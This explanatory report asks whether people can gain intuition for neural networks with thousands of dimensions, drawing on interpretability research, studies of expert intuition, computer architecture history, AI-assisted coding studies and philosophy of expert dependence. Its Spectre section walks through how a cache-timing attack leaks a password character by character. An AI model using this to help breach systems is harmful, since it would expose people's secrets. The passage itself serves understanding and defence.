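# Can people build intuition for systems with thousands of dimensions?

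## The question and the argument behind it

People who build large technical systems usually understand a few parts well and the rest only well enough to use them. A programmer can write an application for millions of users without knowing any of the basic operations the processor carries out to run it. This does little harm, because someone else understands the processor and has made sure it works.

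A large language model is the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A researcher who looks inside one can read off a list of, say, 4,096 numbers at one point in its computation and print each to as many decimal places as she likes. Anthropic, which makes Claude, describes a model's internal state as a long list of numbers without a clear meaning. No engineer chose the numbers or wrote down what they stand for, so she can't ask a colleague what they mean.

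Can people come to master such a system anyway, as they have mastered computers? According to Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, the conventional answer for decades was no, and researchers regarded these models as black boxes. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability now assume the opposite, and try to use the numbers inside a trained network to work out the algorithms it runs. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), who work in that field at Anthropic, wrote that the mechanisms behind language models' abilities were still mostly unknown.

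### What the numbers are

A neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another through many simple steps. An artificial neuron multiplies each number in the list by a fixed weight and adds up the results. If the list is 2, 3, 5 and the weights are 1, −1 and 2, the neuron computes 2 − 3 + 10 = 9. It then usually applies a simple rule to the sum, such as replacing a negative result with zero. Many neurons side by side make a layer, and the outputs of one layer become the inputs to the next. In a language model, the first list encodes a piece of text, and the last list gives a probability for each possible next word.

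Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* explains that researchers start with random values for a model's parameters, the weights and similar numbers of which a large model can have billions or even trillions. They then give the model a large amount of text in which to predict the next word. After each attempt, a separate algorithm, rather than a person, adjusts the parameters so that the correct word becomes slightly more likely. The model repeats this process trillions of times. Martin Wattenberg, a Harvard researcher, compares the work to growing tomatoes, because a gardener can water and weed a plant without knowing how it works.

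The outputs of a layer at a given moment form an activation vector, which changes with every new piece of text, while the weights stay fixed after training. If a layer has three neurons and their outputs are 2, 3 and 5, the vector gives a point in ordinary space that is two steps east, three north and five up. Each independent number needed to describe the layer's state is a dimension, so this state has three. In the same sense, a vector of 4,096 numbers gives a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Red Hat's *How neural networks might actually think* (2025) describes much interpretability research as tracking how this point moves as the model processes its input.

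Only independent numbers count as separate dimensions. If the third number always equalled the sum of the first two, as it happens to in this example, every possible state would lie on one flat sheet and two numbers would be enough. The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, similarly notes that brain activity typically occupies only part of the space open to it, and that a curved surface within that part may need even fewer numbers. The length of the list is therefore an upper limit on how many dimensions a network's states use.

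Two directions in such a space are orthogonal when they are at right angles, so moving along one changes nothing along the other. A direction can involve more than one neuron. For example, the direction (1, 1, 0) gives the sum of the first two outputs, which is 5 for the state (2, 3, 5). Moving one step along (1, −1, 0) changes the state to (3, 2, 5) but leaves that sum at 5. Two directions are orthogonal if multiplying them entry by entry and adding the products gives zero, as it does here: 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) + 0 × 0 = 0. The same test works for 4,096 entries. A space of three dimensions has room for three mutually orthogonal directions and a space of 4,096 has room for 4,096, though far more will fit if the angles can be slightly off. If a network encodes two properties of a text along orthogonal directions, a researcher can alter one property without changing the other, so the directions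 can be used much like separate parts.

The long list differs from the short one in its number of states. If each output could only be high or low, three neurons would allow 8 combinations. With 4,096 neurons the count is 2 to the power of 4,096, which has more than 1,200 digits, so nobody will learn such a system by going through its states one at a time.

### Intuition and understanding

Psychologists have studied intuition mostly in people whose work demands fast judgment. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) describe nurses in neonatal intensive care who could detect a life-threatening infection in an infant before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses could not explain how they did it, but interviewers drew out a range of cues, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. Kahneman and Klein adopt the definition of Herbert Simon,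 who had studied chess masters. He defined intuition as nothing more than recognition, in which a cue in the situation gives the expert access to something in memory, and the memory supplies the answer.

On this account, intuition is the ability, gained by practice, to judge quickly and correctly without working the answer out. An outsider can test for this ability, and it doesn't require the expert to picture anything.

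Offert (2017) disagrees, arguing in *"I know it when I see it". Visualization and Intuitive Interpretability* that we have to visualize a model to understand it intuitively. In his view, high-dimensional spaces have no equivalent in the physical world, so any picture of one is already an interpretation, squeezed into three dimensions or fewer. He also doubts that human concepts can approximate a model's internal states at all. If intuition did require mental pictures, the answer to this report's question would be no, since nobody can picture 4,096 directions at right angles. Settling the question that easily seems a poor reason to adopt the requirement, given that the nurses managed without a picture of the infection. But Offert's worry about pictures still applies under the other definition, because a researcher who practises on flattened plots may develop intuition for the plots and not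 for the original space.

Kahneman and Klein argue that practice builds skilled intuition only under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, and the person must have an adequate opportunity to learn them. Fire commanders, who can often sense that a building is about to collapse, meet both conditions. Political experts making long-term forecasts do not meet both, and Philip Tetlock found that they forecast no better than untrained newspaper readers. Confidence is little help in telling the two groups apart, because a false intuition does not feel false to the person who has it.

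Anyone who claims an intuition for neural networks should be tested on examples they haven't seen before. Whether their score counts as evidence of intuition depends partly on what it is compared with. Researchers who admire experts tend to compare them with their peers, while sceptics compare them with a simple statistical formula. The formula is a harder test. In the twenty or so studies that the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed in 1954, it beat the human judges in almost every case.

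Understanding is different from recognition. A nurse can recognise an infection without knowing how the bacteria multiply. Shallow understanding of a part means knowing what it does and how to use it, while deep understanding means knowing how it works well enough to predict its behaviour in new conditions, repair it or rebuild it. Jim Keller, who has designed processors at AMD and Apple, makes nearly the same distinction in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Jim Keller* episode, using bread as his example. A recipe is a very efficient way to get a loaf but doesn't help with an omelet, whereas somebody who understands cooking can make both.

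*Understanding Biology in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets out the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld's account, which treats understanding as a matter of degree and its depth as a kind of compression. If two people have memorised the same amount about a subject, the one who can generate more further information from it understands the subject better.

By any of these measures, people understand some parts of neural networks much better than others. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. Students learn how that code works, and practitioners can vary it and reuse it for new problems. But Lillicrap and Kording judge that our understanding of the millions of weights produced by training is massively shallower. By their demanding standard,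 a language that really described how trained networks work would let a programmer write a powerful network directly, without training.

### The argument in five steps

Whether that lopsidedness is permanent depends on an argument that no single author has made in full. Its steps come from engineers, psychologists and interpretability researchers.

1. One mind can understand only a few parts of a large system deeply.
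2. People build and master large systems all the same, because they divide the labour of understanding.
3. The division works because people can use a part without understanding it.
4. A trained network either has parts of that kind or it does not.
5. So human mastery of it is either a matter of organisation or out of reach.

Time is the main limit on what one person can master. Kahneman and Klein cite an estimate that chess masters put in 10,000 hours to acquire their skill. They also think expertise is normally patchy even within a profession, so an auditor who is expert in accounts receivable may be much worse at spotting fraud. Keller said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that chips keep growing while people do not get much smarter, and that an engineer who constantly unpacks everything for deeper understanding never finishes anything.

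Engineers deal with this by dividing the design. Keller describes an organisation of 1,000 people building one computer. People work well in teams of ten and can still know one another in teams of up to a hundred, but beyond that size an organisation needs internal boundaries. One team turns transistors into logic cells, another turns the cells into functional units such as adders, and a third assembles the units into a computer.

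These boundaries hold because each team works at an abstraction layer, a level of description that people can use without knowing the level beneath. What makes this safe is a contract, a stated promise of what the layer will do for whoever uses it. The promise for an adder is that the output will be the sum of the inputs. Its designers may rearrange the inside as they please so long as that stays true, and if it stops being true there is somebody to complain to. (The best-known contract in computing is the instruction set, the list of basic operations that a processor's makers promise it will carry out.)

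The fourth step of the argument goes beyond settled engineering practice, and researchers disagree about it. Chris Olah, one of the first people to try to understand the internals of neural networks systematically, argues for the hopeful view. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), he compares the researcher to an engineer who has a compiled program but no source code. The program's memory is also a high-dimensional space, and the engineer copes by dividing it into variables that she can understand one at a time. Olah argues that interpretability researchers must likewise break activation vectors into pieces that can be understood independently.

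His candidates for the pieces are features, meaning properties of the input that a network represents, usually as directions in its activation space. Single neurons are often unsuitable as pieces. Anthropic's *Interpretability info sheet* contrasts the components of ordinary programs, which each have a clear purpose, with neurons, which do not correspond to individual concepts and are more like letters of the alphabet. Networks could still have parts other than neurons. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) gives a general reason to expect such parts, arguing that a network that handles unseen data well must have exploited regularities in its training data, and that internal structure forms as it does so. However, the paper uses "structure" to mean only compressibility, and something compressible does not necessarily divide into pieces that people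 can use.

The doubters think that neural networks are more like the weather than like software. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* classes them as complex systems, in which huge numbers of components interact through countless weak connections. Meteorologists do not trace individual molecules, and on this view researchers should not expect to get far by starting from individual neurons. Some laboratory findings fit this view. Quanta Magazine reports that researchers have switched off part of a model and seen other components take over its function, and that a model may follow different procedures for slight variations of the same task.

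Lillicrap and Kording have a separate objection: people can understand a system through a description only if the description is compact. Three rules are enough for unbeatable tic-tac-toe, although the game can unfold in 255,168 ways. No such short list is known for Go, and any handful of rules leaves out most of the skill. They expect human-like performance to be at least as hard to summarize, because it requires so many plain facts about the world that can't be derived from a principle, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns hold them.

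Olah would accept that the description is long but deny that this rules out understanding. A compiled operating system is also very large, and reverse engineers can often understand such systems eventually. The two positions differ more on what understanding requires than on what networks are like. People can divide up a description that is too long for one person to hold in mind, so length alone does not defeat the argument. Entanglement would defeat it, because no one could then learn one part of the network without learning the rest.

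The either-or in the last two steps is also less strict than it looks. A network could have clean parts for some tasks and a tangle for others. It could also have clean parts without a contract, since nobody designed them or undertakes to keep them working on unfamiliar inputs or after the next round of training. And people may be able to master a system that has no usable parts by using a coarse variable, a single number that summarises many details and still predicts what matters, as temperature does for a gas. Lillicrap and Kording doubt that this carries over to brains, which they liken to trained networks. The atoms of a gas are interchangeable and keep traces of their past only briefly, whereas each brain cell may be unique and bear traces of the animal's whole life.

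"Mastery" is also ambiguous. If a thousand specialists each understood a thousandth of a network, people would have mastered it in the sense that they have mastered computers, but there might still be no one with any intuition for the whole network.

### Geometry, mechanism and behaviour

"Intuition for a system with thousands of dimensions" can mean at least three abilities, and a person may have one without the others.

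One kind of intuition is a quick and correct sense of the geometry of the space, meaning how distances, angles and volumes behave when there are thousands of independent directions. This behavior is as regular as anything in mathematics, but people grow up in three dimensions and don't get the chance to learn it. Experiments that train people in a four-dimensional maze are relevant to this ability, as are the habits of mathematicians who work in high-dimensional spaces every day. Neither would show that anyone understands a neural network, just as a mechanic with a perfect sense of ordinary space may still not know what is wrong with an engine.

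Another kind is intuition for the mechanism, which would let a researcher judge what a network is computing by looking at its weights and activations. The last two steps of the argument are chiefly about this kind. The evidence comes from a small network that researchers have understood completely and a large language model that they have mapped in part. Two scientists also tested the methods by studying a microprocessor as though it were a brain, since they already knew how it worked. Practice is at least possible here, because researchers can alter activations as well as read them. Quanta Magazine describes how they copy activations from a model's response to one prompt into its response to another and see what changes.

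The remaining ability is to predict a model's behaviour, including what it will answer, where it will fail and how a change of wording will affect it. This needs no access to the model's internals, and anyone who uses a chatbot gets feedback within seconds. It is less clear that models behave regularly enough for people to develop intuition about them, because researchers have found models changing procedure between near-identical tasks. Tests in which people predict a language model's answers address this question directly. The case of the chess grandmasters who took lessons from a network falls between behaviour and mechanism, since researchers extracted the lessons from the network's internal activations but scored the grandmasters on the moves they chose.

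Some programmers never learn an instruction set, and there are scientific results that no one person understands. These examples test the first three steps of the argument, by examining whether people get by on shallow understanding of most things and what must be in place for that to be safe. They don't concern any of these abilities in particular.

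## Programmers and the instruction set

### One line of code

Suppose a programmer writes the line `total = price + tax`, where the price is 20 and the tax is 4. The rules of her programming language ensure that the total will be 24, so she can ignore where the machine keeps the numbers and in what order it fetches them.

A compiler, a program that translates source text into the processor's basic operations, settles those matters for her. *Architecture of the IBM System/360* (Amdahl, Blaauw and Brooks, 1964) describes a sequence for adding two numbers and storing the result: LOAD, ADD, STORE. LOAD copies the price from memory into a register, one of a few storage places that the processor works with directly. ADD adds the tax to the number in the register, and STORE copies the sum to the total's place in memory. On the IBM machines, the processor finds each place in memory by adding a small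 offset, from 0 to 4,095, to a base address in another register. The compiler chooses the offsets and the base registers, so the programmer doesn't have to think about them.

A compiler writer must know what LOAD, ADD and STORE do, but not how the processor does it. The instruction set is the processor makers' promise about what each instruction will do. After an ADD, for example, the register will hold the sum, whether the circuits added the numbers all at once or a piece at a time.

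The engineers who design those circuits represent 20 in binary as 10100 and 4 as 00100. A simple adder goes through the columns from right to left, as a child does on paper. In each column, a small circuit takes in the two digits and any carry from the column before. It outputs 1 if an odd number of these inputs are 1, and carries 1 to the next column if at least two are. The third column from the right contains two ones, so it gives 0 and carries 1. The result is 11000, which is 24.

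An engineer designing an adder works with logic gates, which take in ones and zeros and output a one or a zero. She can ignore voltages and materials, because other engineers have built the gates from transistors and promise that they will behave this way. Ken Shirriff, a hardware historian, photographed some of these transistors on an Intel Pentium chip for *Intel's $475 million error* (2024). Each one sits where a line of polysilicon, a conducting material, crosses a strip of treated silicon. A signal on the line switches the transistor on, which pulls an output wire down to zero. If several transistors share the wire, it stays at one only while all of them are off, so together they act as a logic gate. The circuit designer relies on each transistor to switch on and off cleanly, and leaves the physics of silicon to the people who manufacture the chip.

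### One contract for six machines

The instruction set is where hardware and software meet. In System/360, a family of computers announced in 1964, IBM's engineers deliberately made it a contract. By then, programmers and engineers had begun to see the same machine differently. A register that a programmer uses in every line may not be a separate component, because the engineer may have put it in part of the main memory. Amdahl and colleagues say that this difference did not exist in the computers of the 1950s. They used the word "architecture" for the machine as the programmer sees it, excluding data flow, logical design and physical construction.

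The family had six models, and the fastest was about 50 times as fast as the slowest. The smallest model moved data 8 bits at a time, so a 32-bit number traveled in four pieces, while the largest moved 64 bits at once. Five models looked up the steps of each instruction in a read-only memory, and the sixth had circuits for them. The sixteen general registers were in core memory on some models and made of transistors on others. A compiled version of `total = price + tax` would still run unchanged on all six.

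Amdahl and colleagues carefully defined this compatibility to mean that a valid program that runs on one configuration will run on any other with at least the same storage, devices and optional features. The programming manual lists the results of every dependable operation and identifies the results of invalid operations that programmers should not rely on. Programs that break the manual's rules may give different results on different models. The definition also excludes programs whose logic depends implicitly on how long they take to run, because the designers wanted machines of very different speeds.

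Programmers also had to follow rules, such as starting each fixed-length number at a memory address that was a multiple of its length. Only the large models needed this rule. Amdahl and colleagues worried that programmers would write invalid programs that "might work beautifully on small models but not on large ones," so they had all six models detect violations and interrupt the program. Hardware faults caused a different kind of interruption, which helped people distinguish them from programming mistakes.

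The shared instruction set had drawbacks for the small models, where LOAD, ADD, STORE was noticeably slower than a sequence that worked directly on memory. The designers had to weigh such drawbacks against the needs of the large models. They also made the new architecture incompatible with IBM's existing products where they thought that necessary. *Case study*, a retrospective on the System/360 and its successor the System/370, nevertheless describes the architecture as still a viable interface after 23 years of technological change. According to the Computer History Museum, Amdahl's design influenced later generations of IBM mainframes, including some that are still available.

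### When ignorance is safe

The design by Amdahl and colleagues suggests four conditions that together let a programmer leave the details of the processor to other people, though they were not trying to explain when people can do without such knowledge.

1. **There is a written contract.** Without one, she could learn what ADD does only by trying it, and she couldn't tell a dependable result from an accident of the machine on her desk.
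2. **The people below are free to change how they keep it.** If her program relied on details beneath the contract, every improvement to the hardware might break it, and she would have to follow the hardware after all.
3. **Failures are rare, and people can trace them to a layer.** If one addition in a thousand went wrong, she would have to check them all. If nobody could tell which layer was at fault, everyone would have to learn every layer to find out.
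4. **Somebody understands each layer deeply.** A promise is of little use if nobody can tell why it has failed or make it good.

The first two conditions come almost directly from the paper. The interruptions serve the third, as do the built-in aids for locating hardware faults. The designers considered these aids essential because diagnosis was the largest problem in servicing. The fourth could be taken for granted at IBM in 1964, because the people who had designed the machines worked for the company that sold them.

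### The Pentium division bug

Intel released the Pentium in 1993 with a faster method of division. Long division is slow partly because each digit of the answer must be exactly right before the next step. The Pentium's method allows negative digits, so a later digit can correct an earlier one. In base 10, for example, if the first digit of 29 comes out as 3 instead of 2, the next can be −1, because 3 × 10 − 1 = 29. Each digit can therefore be approximate, so the chip can look it up in a table of 2,048 entries. The Pentium works in base 4 and uses the digits from −2 to 2.

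Five entries that should have contained 2 contained 0, and the method cannot recover from so large an error. As Shirriff explains, each step starts with the ratio of the remainder to the divisor, subtracts the chosen digit and multiplies the result by 4. The ratio has to stay between −8/3 and 8/3, or later digits can't make up the difference. If the ratio is 2.6, choosing the digit 2 leaves 0.6, which becomes 2.4 and is still in range. Choosing 0 leaves 2.6, which becomes 10.4 and is out of range.

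This clearly violated the standard the Pentium followed, under which the result of a division should be accurate to the last bit. Errors were rare, and *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug* (Pratt, 2005) put the rate at one in every 9 billion random double-precision divisions, or one in 75 minutes of continuous division. *The Mathematics of the Pentium Division Bug* (Edelman, 1997) proved that for numbers between 1 and 2 the worst error is on the order of 0.00001.

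Thomas Nicely, a mathematics professor, noticed the bug because he was computing known quantities alongside unknown ones. On 13 June 1994, his count of the prime numbers up to a certain point disagreed with the published value. Dr. Dobb's, a magazine for programmers, reported that he first searched the 3,000 lines of his own program for mistakes. He then found a bug in his compiler and for a while thought it was the cause, before he traced the error to the processor.

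Three different Pentium computers gave him the wrong answer for 1 divided by 824,633,702,441, while his older computers gave the right one. Processors with the same instruction set must give the same result for the same division, so if two disagree, at least one is faulty, and there is no need to search the program any further.

Nicely could locate the fault but not repair it. Intel's engineers had found the error in their own tests in May and had quietly begun to correct the design. Programmers did not have to rewrite their divisions for the corrected chip, because only the pattern of transistors behind the table had changed. The old pattern used 112 rows of a grid, and the new one used 74.

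Tim Coe, an engineer outside Intel who had designed similar circuits for another company, worked out the Pentium's division method from its wrong answers alone. It was harder to establish why entries were missing from the division table. Janeba's *The Pentium Problem* reports both Intel's explanation, an error in a script that loaded the table into the hardware, and a rival claim that somebody had wrongly proved the entries would never be used. Thirty years after the recall, Shirriff examined the transistor pattern under a microscope and found 16 missing entries, 11 of them harmless. He concluded that the cause was a mathematical mistake in the definition of the table, not a faulty script.

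The arrangement worked by the four conditions, but slowly, and the delay had little to do with anybody's understanding. Intel's engineers knew about the fault months before its customers did. When Nicely called, technical support brushed him off. Intel then offered new chips only to customers who could persuade an engineer that they needed the accuracy. It agreed to replace everyone's, at a cost of $475 million, only after IBM had stopped shipping Pentium computers. Deep understanding in one company protects people elsewhere only if they can make that company act on it.

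### Spectre and Meltdown

In 2018 researchers disclosed two families of attack, Spectre and Meltdown, that work even though every instruction gives the correct result. Both exploit the way modern processors work ahead. When a program reaches a decision that depends on a number that hasn't yet arrived from memory, the processor predicts the outcome and continues. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results and goes back. Programmers could ignore this because the instruction set specifies only the results that remain afterwards.

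However, the discarded work leaves traces in the cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data. *SoK* (2021), a study of software defences against Spectre, explains that the processor doesn't restore the cache when it goes back. An attacker can use these traces to read secrets.

Suppose a program stores a password in memory right after a list of ten public numbers, and checks that any requested position is between 1 and 10 before it reads the list. An attacker makes many valid requests, until the processor predicts that the check will succeed. Then he requests position 11. Before the check finishes, the processor reads the first character of the password, stored as, say, the number 83. If the program's next step uses that number to choose which of 256 places in memory to fetch, the processor fetches place 83 into the cache. When the check fails, the processor cancels everything the programmer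 could see, but place 83 stays in the cache. The attacker then times how long each of the 256 places takes to read. Place 83 is the fastest, so he has learned one character of the password.

In *Spectre Attacks* (2018), researchers wrote a small program with secret data in its memory and used a second program to read all of that memory. The attack also worked in JavaScript, the language of web pages, and got past the barriers that a browser puts around a page's code. In Meltdown, a related attack, the processor works ahead past a read that the program has no permission to make, and the forbidden data leaves a similar trace before the processor enforces the permission check.

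Both the program and the processor conformed to the contract. The secrets leaked through timing, which is close to what Amdahl and colleagues had set aside in 1964 when they excluded programs that depend implicitly on execution time. Because the contract didn't cover speed, engineers were free to build faster machines, and prediction was one way they did so. They were also free to build a processor that leaked secrets without violating the contract.

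The condition about failures also needs tightening because of these attacks. Nicely had a wrong result to trace, but a victim of Spectre has none because the program's results are all correct. Rarity also means little when someone is trying to cause the failure. Pratt's rate for the Pentium bug assumes random data, but anyone who knows a pair of numbers that triggers the bug can get a wrong answer every time.

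The repair was less tidy than Intel's new table. *SoK* discusses software defences, particularly for cryptography and for programs that must run untrusted code. Processor specialists found the problem and have been containing it since, but the people who write such programs now have to think about the cache, which the contract had allowed them to ignore. *Penetrating Shields* (2023), a study of defences against memory attacks, notes that many variants of both attacks have followed.

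### Leaky abstractions

Some programmers think that such ignorance was never really possible. One of them, Joel Spolsky, co-founder of the software company Fog Creek, argued this in *The Law of Leaky Abstractions* (2002), an essay on his site Joel on Software. His law covers abstraction layers in general: "All non-trivial abstractions, to some degree, are leaky."

One of his examples is TCP, which computers use to send email and web pages reliably over the internet. It runs on top of another method, IP, which can lose messages or deliver them out of order. TCP checks what arrives and has anything missing sent again. But it can't help if the network cable is cut, and everything becomes slow if the network is overloaded. Database languages leak in a similar way. They are meant to let a programmer describe the data she wants and ignore how the database finds it. But some queries run thousands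 of times slower than logically equivalent ones, and she has to study the database's procedure to find out why.

Spolsky concludes that abstractions save programmers time working but not time learning. When an abstraction leaks, only someone who understands the layer beneath it can deal with the problem competently. Programming therefore gets harder to master as the tools improve, because programmers have to learn each new layer as well as the old ones.

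Coding Horror's *All Abstractions Are Failed Abstractions* includes a reply that calls the law of leaky abstractions "overly dogmatic". Software for calculating with very large whole numbers, for example, gives the same results no matter how the processor multiplies. The reply adds that without abstractions all code would be interdependent and impossible to maintain. That is a good argument for abstractions, but it doesn't show who should deal with the leaks.

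Even if Spolsky's law holds for every layer, it doesn't follow that every programmer has to know every layer. The Pentium bug shows this for one kind of leak. The fault was the same in every affected chip, so a few specialists could find the cause and one new design could fix it. Millions of people had the faulty processor, but hardly any of them had to learn how it divides.

His advice is sounder for slow queries. The cause of each one depends on the particular program and its data, so no specialist can fix them all at once, and the programmer needs some knowledge of how the database works. But she usually needs to understand only the next layer down. Database engineers provide the tool for inspecting a query's procedure, and she can use it without knowing anything about adders.

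### Code written by AI models

In 2002 Spolsky worried that beginners who relied on tools that generate code had no idea what to do when something went wrong. By 2025 AI models were writing code from requests in ordinary English. These requests are only partly like another layer on top of the programming language, which is itself a layer on top of the instruction set, because nobody guarantees what a request in English will produce.

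Suppose the till's programmer asks a model to "add the tax to the price". With a price of 20 and a tax of 4, the answer is 24 if the tax is an amount of money and 20.80 if it is a percentage. The line `total = price + tax` can only give 24, and a compiler that produced 20.80 would have a bug that its maker would have to fix. A model may interpret the English sensibly, but it may also interpret it differently tomorrow or after an update, and the programmer couldn't point to a rule that anyone had broken.

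A programmer who uses a language model to write code can specify part of what the code must do, for example by writing tests it must pass. She can also read the code. It is normally in a programming language, so the compiler and the layers below it still work as specified, and a mistake in the code can be traced like any other. But someone has to understand the code well enough to notice the mistake.

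Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether programmers who use an AI assistant acquire that understanding. They recruited 52 people who had used Python for more than a year and wrote it at least weekly, but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at the same time. A randomly chosen half could consult a chat assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could see their code and would write the complete solution if asked.

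The participants had up to 35 minutes to build a timer that printed every passing second while other functions ran, and a program that fetched records and handled missing ones. Then, without any AI, they took a 27-point quiz on the ideas they had just used. They had to find errors, explain what code does and answer questions about concepts. Shen and Tamkin left out questions on writing code because exact syntax is easy to look up.

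People who had used the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on average, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations (p = 0.010). Shen and Tamkin describe the difference as 17%, although 4.15 out of 27 is closer to 15%. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, gives the averages as 50% for people who used the assistant and 67% for the others. Those who used it finished about two minutes sooner, but this difference was not statistically significant. All of them completed the second task, while four of the 26 others did not.

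The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without the assistant ran into more errors during the tasks and had to resolve them on their own. Finding errors is also the skill people most need to take responsibility for code they haven't written.

The average conceals large differences in how people used the assistant. From screen recordings, Shen and Tamkin sorted most of the group into six patterns:

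| Use of the assistant | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find or check errors, again and again | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
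| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |

People in the first and fourth patterns worked in almost the same way until the code was in place. Then two of them asked questions about it and four did not. With groups this small the scores are only suggestive, and participants chose their own way of working, so those who asked questions may have been more curious or more able. The trial was also short, with the quiz straight after the tasks, and Anthropic acknowledges that it doesn't settle how skills change over a longer period. The assistant was an older kind that answers questions in a chat window. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with tools that write code on their own, because people don't have to work out what to ask.

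Results from other trials conflict on the average effect of AI assistance on learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial with 211 participants in which access to an assistant raised later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, with most of the gain remaining a week later. In another set of trials, with 1,222 participants, assistance lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42. The pattern within the groups was more consistent. People who asked for explanations tended to keep or gain skill, while those who asked for text or solutions tended to lose it. Here too, participants chose how to use the assistant, so the way they used it may not have caused the difference.

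Someone who pastes in code without understanding it is in a different position from a programmer who has never heard of polysilicon. She doesn't understand the layer she works in, and there may be no specialist who understands it for her. People can still close this gap later, because the code is text in a language with published rules and another programmer can read it. The weights of the model that wrote the code can't be read this way, and whether they have parts that people could learn in the same way is still in dispute.

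## Scientific results that no one person understands

### The illusion of explanatory depth

A programmer who has never studied processors usually knows that she hasn't, but people are less aware of what they don't know about ordinary devices. The psychologists Rozenblit and Keil named this lack of awareness the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002.

*Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later study of the illusion, describes their procedure. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated their understanding of how 48 items work, such as a zipper and a can opener. For four of the items, they wrote a step-by-step explanation in which each step caused the next. They also answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. When they rated their understanding again, their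 ratings were lower.

People overestimated their knowledge less for facts such as national capitals, the plots of films and procedures such as cooking pasta, so the illusion is more than general overconfidence. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts interact. For example, someone who asks how a wireless speaker works probably wants to know which button to press, and once she knows, she may mistake this shallow understanding for deep understanding.

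A fall between two ratings is weak evidence by itself, because people often rate themselves higher the first time, even if nothing happens in between. In the first experiment in *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023), 240 people rated their understanding of six devices, tried to explain one, and then rated all six again. The test statistics imply that ratings fell by about 0.3 standard deviations for the device people had explained and by about 0.7 for the five they hadn't. The second figure is larger partly because an average of five ratings varies less by chance, and Meyers and colleagues warn against concluding that the fall itself was greater.

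Their two later experiments added a control group that copied out a text instead of explaining anything. Explaining still lowered people's ratings of how well they understood unrelated things. After trying to explain a zipper, for instance, people reported knowing less about how snow forms. The attempt seems to lower people's confidence generally, as well as exposing a particular gap. The drop in someone's rating for zippers is therefore a poor measure of how much they had overestimated their knowledge of zippers.

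The basic effect has held up well. Mills and Keil (2004), in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, found it in second and fourth graders, and *Revealing the Illusion of Explanatory Depth Can Hinder Persuasion* reports it for a political policy, in a much larger sample than earlier studies used. Other psychologists had reported that explaining a policy also made people's opinions about it less extreme, but that more ambitious claim has not held up. FORRT's *Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists two failed attempts to repeat the finding.

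Education only partly protects people from overrating their understanding. *The Curse of Expertise* (2016) found that better-educated people judged their understanding of familiar topics accurately but overrated it in the subject they had studied at college, apparently because they didn't realise how much detail they had forgotten. A specialist's feeling that she understands something is therefore not enough evidence that she does. Asking her to explain it, or better still to repair it, is a stronger test.

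These experiments support the claim that most of anyone's understanding is shallow. They don't show that it has to be, since most people could learn how a zipper works in an afternoon. In *Folkscience* (2003), Keil argued that people get by with rough frameworks of expectations, which they supplement by judging what other people know and relying on it. He later wrote in *The Feasibility of Folk Science* (2010) that professional scientists may not be so different from lay people in this respect, and yet science somehow works.

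### A paper with 99 authors

*Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985), a philosophical essay about relying on experts, describes a physics paper with 99 authors. The physicists studied charmed particles, which decay almost as soon as they form, by firing a beam of photons into a chamber of hydrogen at Stanford and photographing the tracks that particles left.

William Bugg, a co-author, told Hardwig how much work this took. Making the equipment and improving the accelerator took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps 50 more. Five groups then examined more than two million pictures and measured 300,000 interesting events to find 47 that involved charmed particles. One group, which handled about a third of the data, spent about 60 person-years on it. The total is about 160 person-years, not counting the other four groups' analysis.

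A few of the people who had worked most closely with the data drafted the article, and the team then met to argue over the draft. But Hardwig says many coauthors of such a paper won't know how the team arrived at a given number in it. All 99 coauthors were experimentalists, so none could have made the changes to theory that the result might require. Most theorists could not have run the experiment, and neither group had the skills to design, build and maintain the equipment.

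Hardwig represents this kind of dependence as a chain. Suppose a camera specialist knows that the camera can record very short tracks. A second physicist takes this on trust, and knows that if it is true, certain marks in the pictures are decaying charmed particles. A third knows how many photons the beam delivered. A fourth trusts the second for the number of charmed particles and the third for the number of photons, and uses both numbers to work out how readily photons produce such particles. Finally, somebody reads the result in a journal. Each person has good reasons for what they believe, but nobody has all the evidence for the result.

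Hardwig gives two possible answers to the question of who knows that the result is true. Either the fourth physicist and the reader both know it on trust, without having the evidence and perhaps without fully understanding it, or the group knows it although no individual member does. He leaves the decision to his readers but thinks the second answer may be easier to accept, because it preserves the old idea that knowing something requires understanding it and having evidence for it. A philosopher could reject both answers and deny that such results are knowledge, but Hardwig finds that unattractive because a great deal of science would no longer count as knowledge either.

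Kant would have objected to so much trust, because he held that people should think for themselves. Hardwig replies that a talented person could perhaps stop relying on any one expert, but not on all of them at once. If she tried, she would replace well-tested beliefs with crude ones of her own. He offers himself as an example, since his failure at freshman calculus may mean that he could never obtain the evidence for relativity, however long he worked at it.

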